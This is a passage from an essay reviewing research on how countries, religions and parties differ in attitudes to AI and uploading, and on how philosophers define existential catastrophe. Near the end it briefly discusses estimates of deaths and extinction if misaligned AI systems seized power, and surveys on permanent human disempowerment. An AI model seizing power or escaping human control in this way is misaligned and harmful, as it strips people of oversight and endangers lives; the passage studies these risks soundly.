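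Trust in government could make people more or less optimistic about AI. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues cite several studies in which people who trusted their government saw AI more positively, and suggest that this may help explain Chinese optimism. But people who distrust their politicians may also welcome a chatbot that seems fairer. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI, though supporting regulation is different from being optimistic about AI.

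Nobody can cleanly separate these explanations using 15 or 25 countries that differ in all these ways at once. But between 2025 and 2026, the balance of American opinion in Public First's poll moved 13 points towards pessimism, and Ipsos found that excitement in Britain fell eight points. National cultures don't change that much in a year, so something else must be behind these shifts, though culture might explain why some gaps between countries persist.

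### Control over AI or connection with it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu et al., 2024) tests the role of culture more directly, using a theory from cultural psychology about how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings. In an "independent" model, a person is a separate individual who acts on a passive environment. In an "interdependent" model, a person is connected to other people and things, and adjusts to an environment that actively influences them. Earlier research associates the independent model with European Americans, the interdependent model with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans.

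Because AI is part of people's surroundings, the researchers predicted that European Americans would want to control it, while Chinese participants would want to connect with it and would accept AI with more influence of its own. They expected African Americans to fall in between.

In a pilot study, participants picked their ideal from seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes ran between a person and the environment. The pictures were numbered from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The difference between the two American groups was small enough to be due to chance.

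The main study had 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six future systems, such as an AI that manages a home, teaches, protects wildlife or finds errors on an assembly line. They rated how important it is for people to control the system and to feel connected with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also made nine choices between pairs of features for their ideal AI, three of which appear in the last rows of the table:

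| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

A general habit of giving high or low ratings cannot explain the first two rows, because Chinese participants rated connection higher than the others did but control lower. The differences remained after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. African Americans live under the same government and in the same economy as European Americans, yet they wanted more connection with AI, so national conditions can't explain all of the differences.

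Even so, the result for control was the weakest. Cultural group explained only about 5% of the variation in how important people considered control, compared with 33% for the nine choices combined. Chinese participants still rated control well above the midpoint and almost as highly as connection, so they seem to want both.

The theory remains partly untested. Participants in the main study did not complete the picture task, so Ge and colleagues could not check whether those who saw themselves as more interdependent were the ones who wanted connection. Chinese participants might instead have wanted connection because they had encountered friendlier AI products or seen kinder robots in films. The samples were small and came from online platforms, and more than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were men.

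Participants were imagining a better home assistant or wildlife monitor, so the last row of the table doesn't show that half of Chinese people would let AI take charge. Wanting such a system to have feelings may make someone more open to digital minds, but also more worried about mistreating them. A wish for connection with AI also doesn't support replacing humanity, since that would leave nobody for the AI to connect with.

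### Germany and China

Brauner and colleagues asked about some much more dramatic futures. They compared how 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The ratings covered how likely, risky and useful each development seemed, and how positive or negative it would be overall.

Chinese participants gave the developments an average overall rating of about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100, while Germans gave them −12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were. This suggests that they differ more in how they evaluate the developments than in what they expect to happen, although people may have imagined different consequences when they read the same statement. The groups also ranked the developments fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.63). Much of the gap therefore comes from Chinese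 participants giving generally higher ratings, which could partly reflect how people use rating scales.

Chinese and German participants rated some statements very differently. Chinese participants rated AI becoming part of the human body at 50, and Germans rated it at −33. For AI that humans can no longer control, the ratings were −4 and −67. Germans were more positive than Chinese participants about AI with its own consciousness (33 and −6), so neither group was more positive on every statement.

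These contrasts deserve little weight. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so on average about 13 Chinese and 11 German participants rated each one. With so many statements, a few large gaps would appear by chance. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the scales. On average, German participants placed AI destroying humanity on the low-risk side of the scale but rated AI increasing social justice as very risky. The neutral Chinese average (−5) for the statement that AI "destroys humanity" is therefore not good evidence that anyone in China is unconcerned about extinction.

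The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants were young and highly educated, and the Chinese group had far more women than the German group. Brauner and colleagues argue that volunteers like these answer more thoughtfully than paid participants, but that would not make them typical of the Chinese or German population.

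### Do Shinto and Buddhism make people welcome robots?

A popular explanation for East Asian attitudes is religious. Shinto, a Japanese tradition, finds spirits in natural things and sometimes in objects, and many Buddhists distinguish less sharply than Christians do between humans and other beings. According to this explanation, people raised in these traditions more easily accept a robot as a companion, while Christians see it as an intruder. Ge and colleagues quote the roboticist Kohei Ogawa, who says that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". Ge and colleagues did not test this idea, and responses from their Chinese participants would be little evidence about the effect of Shinto.

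Some evidence favours the explanation. A Buddhist temple in Japan has held funerals for hundreds of broken Aibo robot dogs, though Ge and colleagues mention that NASA also held one for a Mars rover. They also cite a study in which German and American participants had a more human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Korean and Japanese participants did.

Direct comparisons of attitudes give the theory less support. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans, so the ranking of countries is uncertain. Two years later, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using a test of how quickly people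 link words and images. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

Robot preachers have also done poorly in temples. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that has a robot preacher, and ran a randomised experiment in a Taoist temple. In both places, people found the robot less credible than a human preacher and were less committed to their religion after hearing it. We would expect this if worshippers accept robots as helpers or pets but doubt that a robot can believe what it preaches.

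South Korea also doesn't fit the theory. South Koreans were the least worried about AI in Pew's survey, but the country has more Christians than Buddhists, and about half its people have no religion. Buddhists also disagree about changing human nature, and those in several Asian countries were closely divided on gene editing.

Religion may still influence how people feel about work. In the dialogue on AI wealth, only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. But if Buddhists made up 3% of the sample, the 10% figure would be based on about 31 people. Other explanations for Japan's reputation for welcoming robots are at least as plausible as Shinto. Japan has an ageing population and too few workers, its government has promoted robots for decades, and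 its children have grown up with heroic robots in comics since the 1950s.

Even if Shinto makes people kinder to robots, that would not make them successionists. Owners who bring a robot dog to a temple are treating it as part of a human family.

### Official language

The Chinese government publicly supports human control of AI, even if Chinese people care less about it than Americans do. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

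An official statement is poor evidence of what a population believes. Leaders have their own reason to insist on control, because an AI system that nobody controlled would threaten their power whatever their citizens thought of it. They also mean something different by "control" than Ge and colleagues did. A participant in that study could, without contradiction, want a home assistant with more autonomy and also want the state to keep strict control of military AI.

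Many people also care which country controls AI. In Public First's poll, people trusted AI models from their own country most, and more than three-quarters said it was important to keep their data there, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

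## Do the groups differ in values, in factual beliefs or in how they read the question?

Among Americans, 81% of people with high religious commitment and 50% of those with low commitment say brain implants cross a line. The two groups may want different things, expect different consequences from implants, or picture different devices when they read the question. The same explanations could apply to disagreements about uploading, and a simple model helps distinguish them.

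Suppose someone who hears the phrase "a world of uploads" thinks of several features that such a world might have. They have some idea of how probable each feature is (p) and how good or bad it would be (its weight, w). Their verdict is the sum of the products:

verdict = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

Two people can then disagree because they have different weights (values), different probabilities (factual beliefs) or different lists of features (readings).

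Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that people survive uploading. She gives survival a weight of 10 and mass death a weight of −10. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that family life will mostly disappear, which she minds only a little (−2). Three other people each differ from her in one way. Ben minds the loss of family life much more (−15). Clara, a Catholic, thinks the chance of survival is only 10%. David pictures a company that owns the computers and can delete anyone who stops paying, and he gives this a 60% probability and a weight of −20.

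| | Survival or death | Loss of family life | Company can delete people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × −2 = −1.6 | Not considered | 6.4 |
| Ben | 8 | 0.8 × −15 = −12 | Not considered | −4 |
| Clara | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 | −1.6 | Not considered | −9.6 |
| David | 8 | −1.6 | 0.6 × −20 = −12 | −5.6 |

Ben, Clara and David would all tell a pollster that a world of uploads is bad. But David would agree with Anna if the pollster ruled out the company. Clara would need an argument that a person can survive without their body, which is an unusual factual question because it isn't clear that any experiment could settle it. Neither ruling out the company nor that argument would change Ben's verdict.

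The model is too simple in some respects. A person who thinks uploading usurps God's role may refuse to weigh it against any benefit. Weights can also depend on other beliefs. Ben, for example, might care about family life mainly because he thinks people are lonely without it.

### Separating beliefs from values

Researchers can hold factual beliefs constant by stating the facts in a vignette. If everyone reads that nobody can delete an upload, David's objection should disappear but Ben's should remain. In the extinction experiments by Schubert and colleagues, telling participants that the future would definitely be happy removed most of the gap between the British public and people devoted to preventing extinction. No published study seems to have used this method to compare religious groups' views on uploading.

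Researchers can also ask about likelihood and value separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated both for 71 possible developments, using a method much like that of Brauner and colleagues' comparison of Germany and China. The two groups' average ratings correlated more strongly for value (0.86) than for likelihood (0.73). The public rated AI destroying humanity or escaping human control as more likely than the experts did.

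So the groups largely agreed about which developments would be better than others, and agreed somewhat less about which will happen. But a correlation ignores differences in overall level, and the public's value ratings were about 16 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100. The value ratings probably also reflect people's factual beliefs and how they read the statements. For example, someone rating the statement that AI acts according to moral concepts has to guess whose morality the AI follows.

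Perceived risk also predicted the public's verdicts more strongly than the experts'. This looks as if the public gives risk more weight, but people who dislike a development may call it risky because they dislike it. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the two groups did not read the same words.

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues separated people's standards from their beliefs about AI. They asked 10,000 people how much eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, matter in six jobs, including judge, doctor and religious worker. Participants then rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

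As the researchers predicted, people were less afraid when they thought AI could meet more of their standards. But fear fell by only about one point out of 100 for each standard met, and the match between people's standards and their beliefs about AI explained just 0.4% of the variation in individual fear. It explained 40% of the variation in average fear between countries and jobs, or 15% after allowing for general differences between the jobs. Averaging across 500 people per country removes most individual differences, so a factor that explains country averages well can be almost useless for predicting what one person thinks.

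Standards alone explained 29% of the variation in these averages, while beliefs about AI's potential explained almost none. Participants rated AI's potential only once, not separately for each job, so those ratings could not explain why people fear AI judges more than AI journalists. The comparison therefore doesn't show that values matter more than facts.

A September 2026 Politico poll seems to show people sharing a belief but weighing it differently. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down if this meant falling behind other countries. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep the lead. Some of them may care more about national power. Others may hold the factual belief that a slowdown would not reduce the danger because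 China would build the same systems anyway.

Americans also differ in what they expect AI to do to the economy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who will win and lose from AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the researchers sorted respondents into four types of belief. These types predicted which policies respondents supported and tended to follow party lines. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies that delay or stop job losses, while more optimistic people preferred policies that help workers adapt. This makes it more plausible that Democrats' gloomier answers about jobs reflect different forecasts. But some people may have chosen their party's policy first and then adopted the forecast that supports it.

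### Does the question mean the same thing to everyone?

Identically worded questions can measure different things in different groups. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested this for a set of questions about support for military AI in nine countries. The questions related to the underlying attitude equally strongly in each country, but people with the same attitude answered differently depending on their country. The scores can therefore show differences in support within a country, but a gap between two countries' average scores does not show which one supports military AI more.

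Comparisons within one country are safer than comparisons between countries. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) points out that comparing a country's graduates with its school-leavers requires only those two groups to understand a question similarly, while ranking 141 countries requires people in all of them to. Most of those countries appear in more than one survey programme, and the programmes' results do not agree.

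By this reasoning, the gap between religious and secular Americans is more trustworthy than the gap between Americans and South Koreans. But people in the same country can also read a question differently, as some respondents did when they associated brain chips with the "mark of the beast". The statistical test in *Beyond Killer Robots* compares patterns in people's answers to several related questions, so it cannot check Pew's single question about whether implants cross a line. Interviewers would instead have to ask religious and secular people what they had pictured.

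Some people have no picture of a future with AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who gave a verdict, 66% were favourable in a group of religious and traditional countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) and 61% in a more secular group that includes Sweden, Japan and the United States.

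However, among people who either gave a verdict or said they had not heard of AI, about 18% of the religious group chose "not heard", compared with 6% of the secular group. Including them makes the favourable shares about 54% for the religious group and 57% for the secular group, which reverses the order. Neither calculation is clearly right. Someone who has never heard of AI is not against it, but might have been less favourable than their compatriots if they had known about it. The counts are also unreliable, since Morocco and Singapore recorded no "not heard" answers, possibly because of how interviewers asked the question.

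Using a different questionnaire does not avoid these problems. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* reviews the standard questionnaires on attitudes to AI and finds that some measure a general feeling for or against AI, while others measure ethical views, or measure thoughts, feelings and behaviour separately. Two groups could therefore differ on one scale but not on another.

### General values and political leaders

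Flanders and Nungsari also tested how well people's broader values predict their verdicts on AI. They sorted respondents into 11 profiles by values and social position, without using their answers about AI. Secular people who are liberal about private choices were the most favourable profile, at 62%, and a group of religious social traditionalists was the least, at 49%. But three other religious profiles were at 60% or 61%, so religion did not divide supporters from critics. Differences between the profiles' averages accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual verdicts.

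The best single predictor was whether people think science and technology make the world better. That view is partly a value and partly a factual belief, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters more. The profiles also cover general values, such as attitudes to authority and sexuality, and would miss any strong disagreement about whether humanity should continue.

Values can influence factual beliefs too. According to the theory of cultural cognition, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their group's idea of a good society. In a 2009 experiment by Kahan and colleagues, Americans read the same balanced information about nanotechnology. People with individualist values became more positive about it, while people with egalitarian values became more negative. If people reacted to information about uploading in the same way,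 teaching the public about it could widen the gap between groups.

Something similar may apply to AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers, and identified individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology as important drivers of attitudes. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Kahan's experiment because it relies on a statistical model of survey answers.

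People can also use political leaders' positions as a shortcut to forming their own. *How new issues become polarized* finds that American legislators of both parties supported early AI policy, partly because there were no established party positions to follow. This may be changing. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily tracking survey, found that Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. The researchers speculate that people may see more to gain from a technology when their own party is in power.

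*Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. In the same poll, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy. When the question mentioned Trump, people seem to have answered about him rather than about AI. But the two questions were about different things, so the poll does not show that a leader can change what people want from AI. An experiment could test that by attributing the same statement about uploading to Trump, to a leading Democrat or to nobody.

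### What group averages hide

A gap of 31 points sounds as if religious and secular Americans live in different moral worlds. Suppose, though, that we pick two people at random and ask them both about brain implants. If a share p of the first person's group objects, and a share q of the second person's group does, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Pew's figures give:

- 0.81 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.19 = 0.50 for a highly committed and a weakly committed person
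- 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 for two weakly committed people
- 0.81 × 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.31 for two highly committed people

A weakly committed person is therefore as likely to disagree with another weakly committed person as with a highly committed one. When a group is evenly split, its members disagree on average with half of any other group, whatever that group thinks. Two highly committed people still disagree about 30% of the time.

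The averages still matter. When a highly committed and a weakly committed person disagree, the highly committed one is the objector in 81% of cases. If highly committed Americans voted on implants among themselves, they would reject them by about four to one. But treating "the religious view" and "the secular view" as two opposing positions ignores most of the disagreement.

By the same calculation, the 11 value profiles look even less like opposing camps. A person from the most favourable profile and one from the least favourable would disagree about AI 50% of the time, compared with 47% for two people from the most favourable profile.

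### Comparing the gaps

It is natural to ask whether religion, party, country or profession divides people most. The table collects gaps from the surveys and experiments, in percentage points:

| Groups | View | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People devoted to preventing extinction and the British public | Extinction is uniquely bad | 62 |
| Republicans and Democrats | Trump is handling AI policy well | 36 |
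| The United States and South Korea | More concerned than excited about AI | About 34 |
| Americans with high and low religious commitment | Brain implants cross a line | 31 |
| Republicans and Democrats | US leadership in AI is very important | 20 |
| The American public and AI researchers | Governments should ban AI with subjective experience | 16 |
| The most and least favourable value profiles | AI is good for humanity | 13 |
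| Democrats and Republicans | Safety matters more than innovation | 7 |
| Democrats and Republicans | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 1 |

Comparing these gaps does not show what divides people most, because the questions differ. The gap between Republicans and Democrats alone ranges from 1 to 36 points, depending on the question. So a small party gap on controlling AI and a large religious gap on implants do not show that religion matters more than politics. Republicans and Democrats might differ greatly on implants, and religious and secular people might agree about controlling AI.

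Some of the groups are also more extreme than others. The United States and South Korea come from opposite ends of a list of 25 countries, so the gap between them is bound to be large. The religious comparison leaves out the 56% of Americans with medium commitment. People who work on preventing extinction are a tiny group who chose that work partly because of their views. The parties, by contrast, each include tens of millions of people who joined for reasons unrelated to AI.

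A fair comparison would ask one large sample the same question about the same future and record each person's religion, party and profession. Researchers could then compare matching groups, such as the most religious quarter of the population with the least religious, and the most conservative quarter with the most liberal.

### How firmly do people hold these views?

Few people have had a reason to form an opinion about uploading before a researcher asks for one. Even opinions about AI in general may be loosely held. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. Some of this change may be chance, because if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, either figure could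 easily move by four points without anyone changing their mind.

A large experiment shows that people's answers move easily and can move back quickly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, and the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

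The statements mostly affected people who had previously leaned the other way, so they brought people's views closer together, unlike the information in Kahan's experiment. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views, but with roughly 750 people per version, they could have missed a lasting effect of three or four points.

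Most participants knew little about the subject. Only 24% of those who read nothing knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, while random guessing among the three answers offered would have produced about 33%. Many seem to have had a definite but mistaken idea of how the technology works, and such mistakes are likely to be even more common with uploading.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the content of articles about AI affected readers' views more than the style. After reading articles about the dangers of AI, 97 Americans thought worse of its impact on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed, which suggests that they had not simply become more negative about everything. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI systems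 in either human-like or purely technical terms, and the choice of terms made little difference to their views. The study did not test whether the effect of the alarming articles lasted.

Experience may also matter. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found in an experiment with 1,041 British adults that using generative AI made people more positive about it and did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk. Nobody can try uploading, which does not exist and may never, so people can judge it only from arguments and stories.

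Little is known about how individual Americans' beliefs about AI change over time. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* says no dataset yet tracks beliefs about AI's effects at work, and plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four rounds over 18 months. Researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly to learn how firmly they hold their views on implants or uploading. The 50% of weakly committed Americans who object to implants may have a settled conviction. But if all weakly committed Americans answered at random, the next survey would also find about 50% against, even though half the group had changed their answer.

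## What disagreement means for the definition of existential catastrophe

Some disagreements about uploads and AI successors would disappear if everyone had the same facts in mind, but Anna and Ben's would not. This is a problem for people who want to prevent existential catastrophes, because the same event could destroy most of the future's value in Ben's view and create most of it in Anna's. How serious the problem is depends on where the definition of existential catastrophe relies on a value judgment, and philosophers' definitions differ on this.

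### From lost potential to lost expected value

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four kinds:

- *Bangs.* Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- *Crunches.* Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically highly enhanced beings.
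- *Shrieks.* Some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers.* A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

Identifying a shriek or a whimper openly depends on a judgment about what is desirable. Crunches depend on a value judgment too, but it is easier to miss. A billion years of peace and good health would count as a crunch if people could never enhance themselves. One of Bostrom's examples is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress. Tegmark's Reversion would also be a crunch if nobody could ever undo it. Bostrom acknowledges that even bangs involve a value judgment, because counting them as disasters assumes that being alive is no worse than being dead.

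Transhumanists can also disagree about what is desirable. Bostrom considers the view that a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in 80 years would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would probably die before it happened. Anna might well agree, but someone who cares only about the very long term would hardly mind the delay. Bostrom leaves open whether the view is right.

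Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept premature extinction in the definition but changed the rest to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced his four kinds of disaster with classes based on technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level:

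| Class | What happens | Criterion, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Descriptive |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Descriptive |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Normative |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | Normative |

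People with different values could agree on whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity, so in that sense the criterion for stagnation is descriptive. But counting stagnation as an existential catastrophe requires a value judgment. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress. Bostrom includes stagnation because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, but that will not persuade people who think nothing is lost if those lives never begin.

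Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth, whatever its species. On this definition, humanity is nowhere near extinction in the world of 2200, and it would survive even in Tegmark's Descendants scenario. If machines without consciousness replaced us, Bostrom would call the result a flawed realization. He also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

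Bostrom does not think existential catastrophes are bad by definition. He writes that every premature extinction counts as one, even if some theories of value treat some extinctions as relatively benign. Two people could therefore agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe but disagree about whether it is bad. They could not disagree in this way about a flawed realization, because calling a future dismally flawed means judging it to be bad.

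Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a different weakness in Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value", whether or not the loss is permanent. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. The takeover counts because it makes good futures much less likely. A later escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

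Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". They don't specify who "we" are, but whether a future like 2200 counts as an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on that.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and included in "humanity" any new moral agents that humans might create. He deliberately left open exactly how the range of possible futures determines our potential.

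In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers three meanings of humanity's "potential". It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible, but then a dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing would leave our potential intact. It could also mean how well we would expect things to go if humanity acted as well as possible, but many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well in them. The remaining option is expected value, and Greaves thinks it is clearer to use that term instead of "potential".

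On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". To apply it to an event C, we need three quantities:

- *E*, the expected value of the future on the evidence we have now
- *E*<sub>C</sub>, what the expected value would be if C happened
- *E*<sub>X</sub>, what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct

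Provided the loss is permanent, C is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > α(*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

The second quantity has to reflect what C would cause, not what it would reveal. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and people later find out. The discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore adjusts the probabilities by considering what would follow if C happened, a procedure called counterfactual imaging.

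Greaves carefully considers which probabilities to use, and accepts that the verdict is relative to an evaluator because people have different evidence. But the formula also needs a single measure of value, and it doesn't specify whose values to use.

### A ban on uploading

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the digital future nearly everyone uploads their minds, and in the biological future nobody does. A transhumanist values the digital future at 1,000 and the biological one at 10. A traditionalist values the digital future at 0 and the biological one at 10. Both value immediate extinction at 0, so the traditionalist thinks the digital future is no better than extinction.

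The transhumanist's expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 505, and the traditionalist's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. A permanent worldwide ban on uploading would make the biological future certain, while universal uploading would make the digital future certain:

| | Transhumanist | Traditionalist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value now | 505 | 5 |
| After a permanent ban | 10 (a 98% loss) | 10 (doubled) |
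| After universal uploading | 1,000 (nearly doubled) | 0 (a 100% loss) |

By the transhumanist's values, the ban is an existential catastrophe and universal uploading is a eucatastrophe, while by the traditionalist's values the reverse is true. Both apply the definition correctly, and they agree about all the probabilities.

The ban can still be a catastrophe for the transhumanist with less extreme numbers. With a 90% threshold, it is one if the digital future is worth more than 190, or 19 times as much as the biological one. With a 50% threshold, the digital future only has to be worth more than 30. The ban also doesn't have to be certain to last. If there were a 1% chance that people would one day repeal it and then upload, the expected value after the ban would be about 20, still a 96% loss. But if potential means the best future still possible, that 1% chance would mean that no potential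 had been lost.

Forecasts matter as well as values. If the digital future had only a 1% chance to begin with, the transhumanist's expected value would start at 19.9, and the ban would destroy only half of it. So two transhumanists with identical values could disagree about whether the ban is an existential catastrophe because one is more optimistic about the technology.

Clara, the Catholic who thinks uploading kills people, might rate the digital future at close to 0 without sharing the traditionalist's values. Greaves's definition can handle this kind of disagreement because it uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, whatever people believe. If Anna and Clara have the same evidence, and it supports only one answer, they cannot both be right about the chance that people survive uploading. The definition provides no similar way to decide between Anna's values and Ben's.

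The formula also fails for people who think some futures are worse than extinction. If the traditionalist valued the digital future at −10, the expected value now would be 0, the same as for extinction. A large fraction of zero is zero, so any permanent change for the worse, however small, would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that her definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. People who reject that assumption would need a different benchmark, which she does not try to provide. They include about one in five of the Americans in Schubert and colleagues' study, who said extinction would not be bad.

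### Specialists count different outcomes

People who work on these risks also disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 leaders and researchers who let the organisers publish their answers in February, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

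The respondents' comments show that they were not all estimating the same thing. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another said that deliberately empowering a successor species that keeps many of our values is different from losing control, even if AIs make the decisions. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

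Such differences can produce different answers from identical forecasts. Suppose two respondents both think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and a separate 20% chance that people willingly hand over all important decisions to AI systems that share their values. The respondent who counts the handover as permanent disempowerment will answer 30%, and the other will answer 10%. The published comments don't show how much of the actual spread in answers arose this way. AI has advanced a great deal since February, so the same people might give different numbers now, but the question would be just as unclear.

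"Extinction" has the same problem as "disempowerment", though it sounds more precise. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions seized power, about half of all living people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. His footnotes clarify that he doesn't count people as dead if they consent to being uploaded or would be fine with it on reflection. He also doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

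By these rules, the uploads of 2200 are alive, and humanity would not be extinct even if the last biological humans joined them. But Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their consent so that they approve of it. Clara would probably say that the uploads have died and that the rewired people are alive but gravely wronged. Greenblatt's rules are reasonable for his purpose of estimating how many people would suffer death or something comparable. But they make whether someone counts as dead depend partly on consent, which a reader who saw only the 25% would not know.

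*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on human extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. The paper still leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of human minds kept running. Critch and Krueger suspected that the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to safety. That is plausible for research that aims to stop AI from killing people against their will, but a government deciding whether to allow mass uploading would find the question harder to set aside.

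Critch and Krueger also point out that humanity could die out willingly, while able to prevent it at every point. They advise readers who care about this distinction to read "human extinction" in some places as "involuntary human extinction."

### Holding that some people are mistaken

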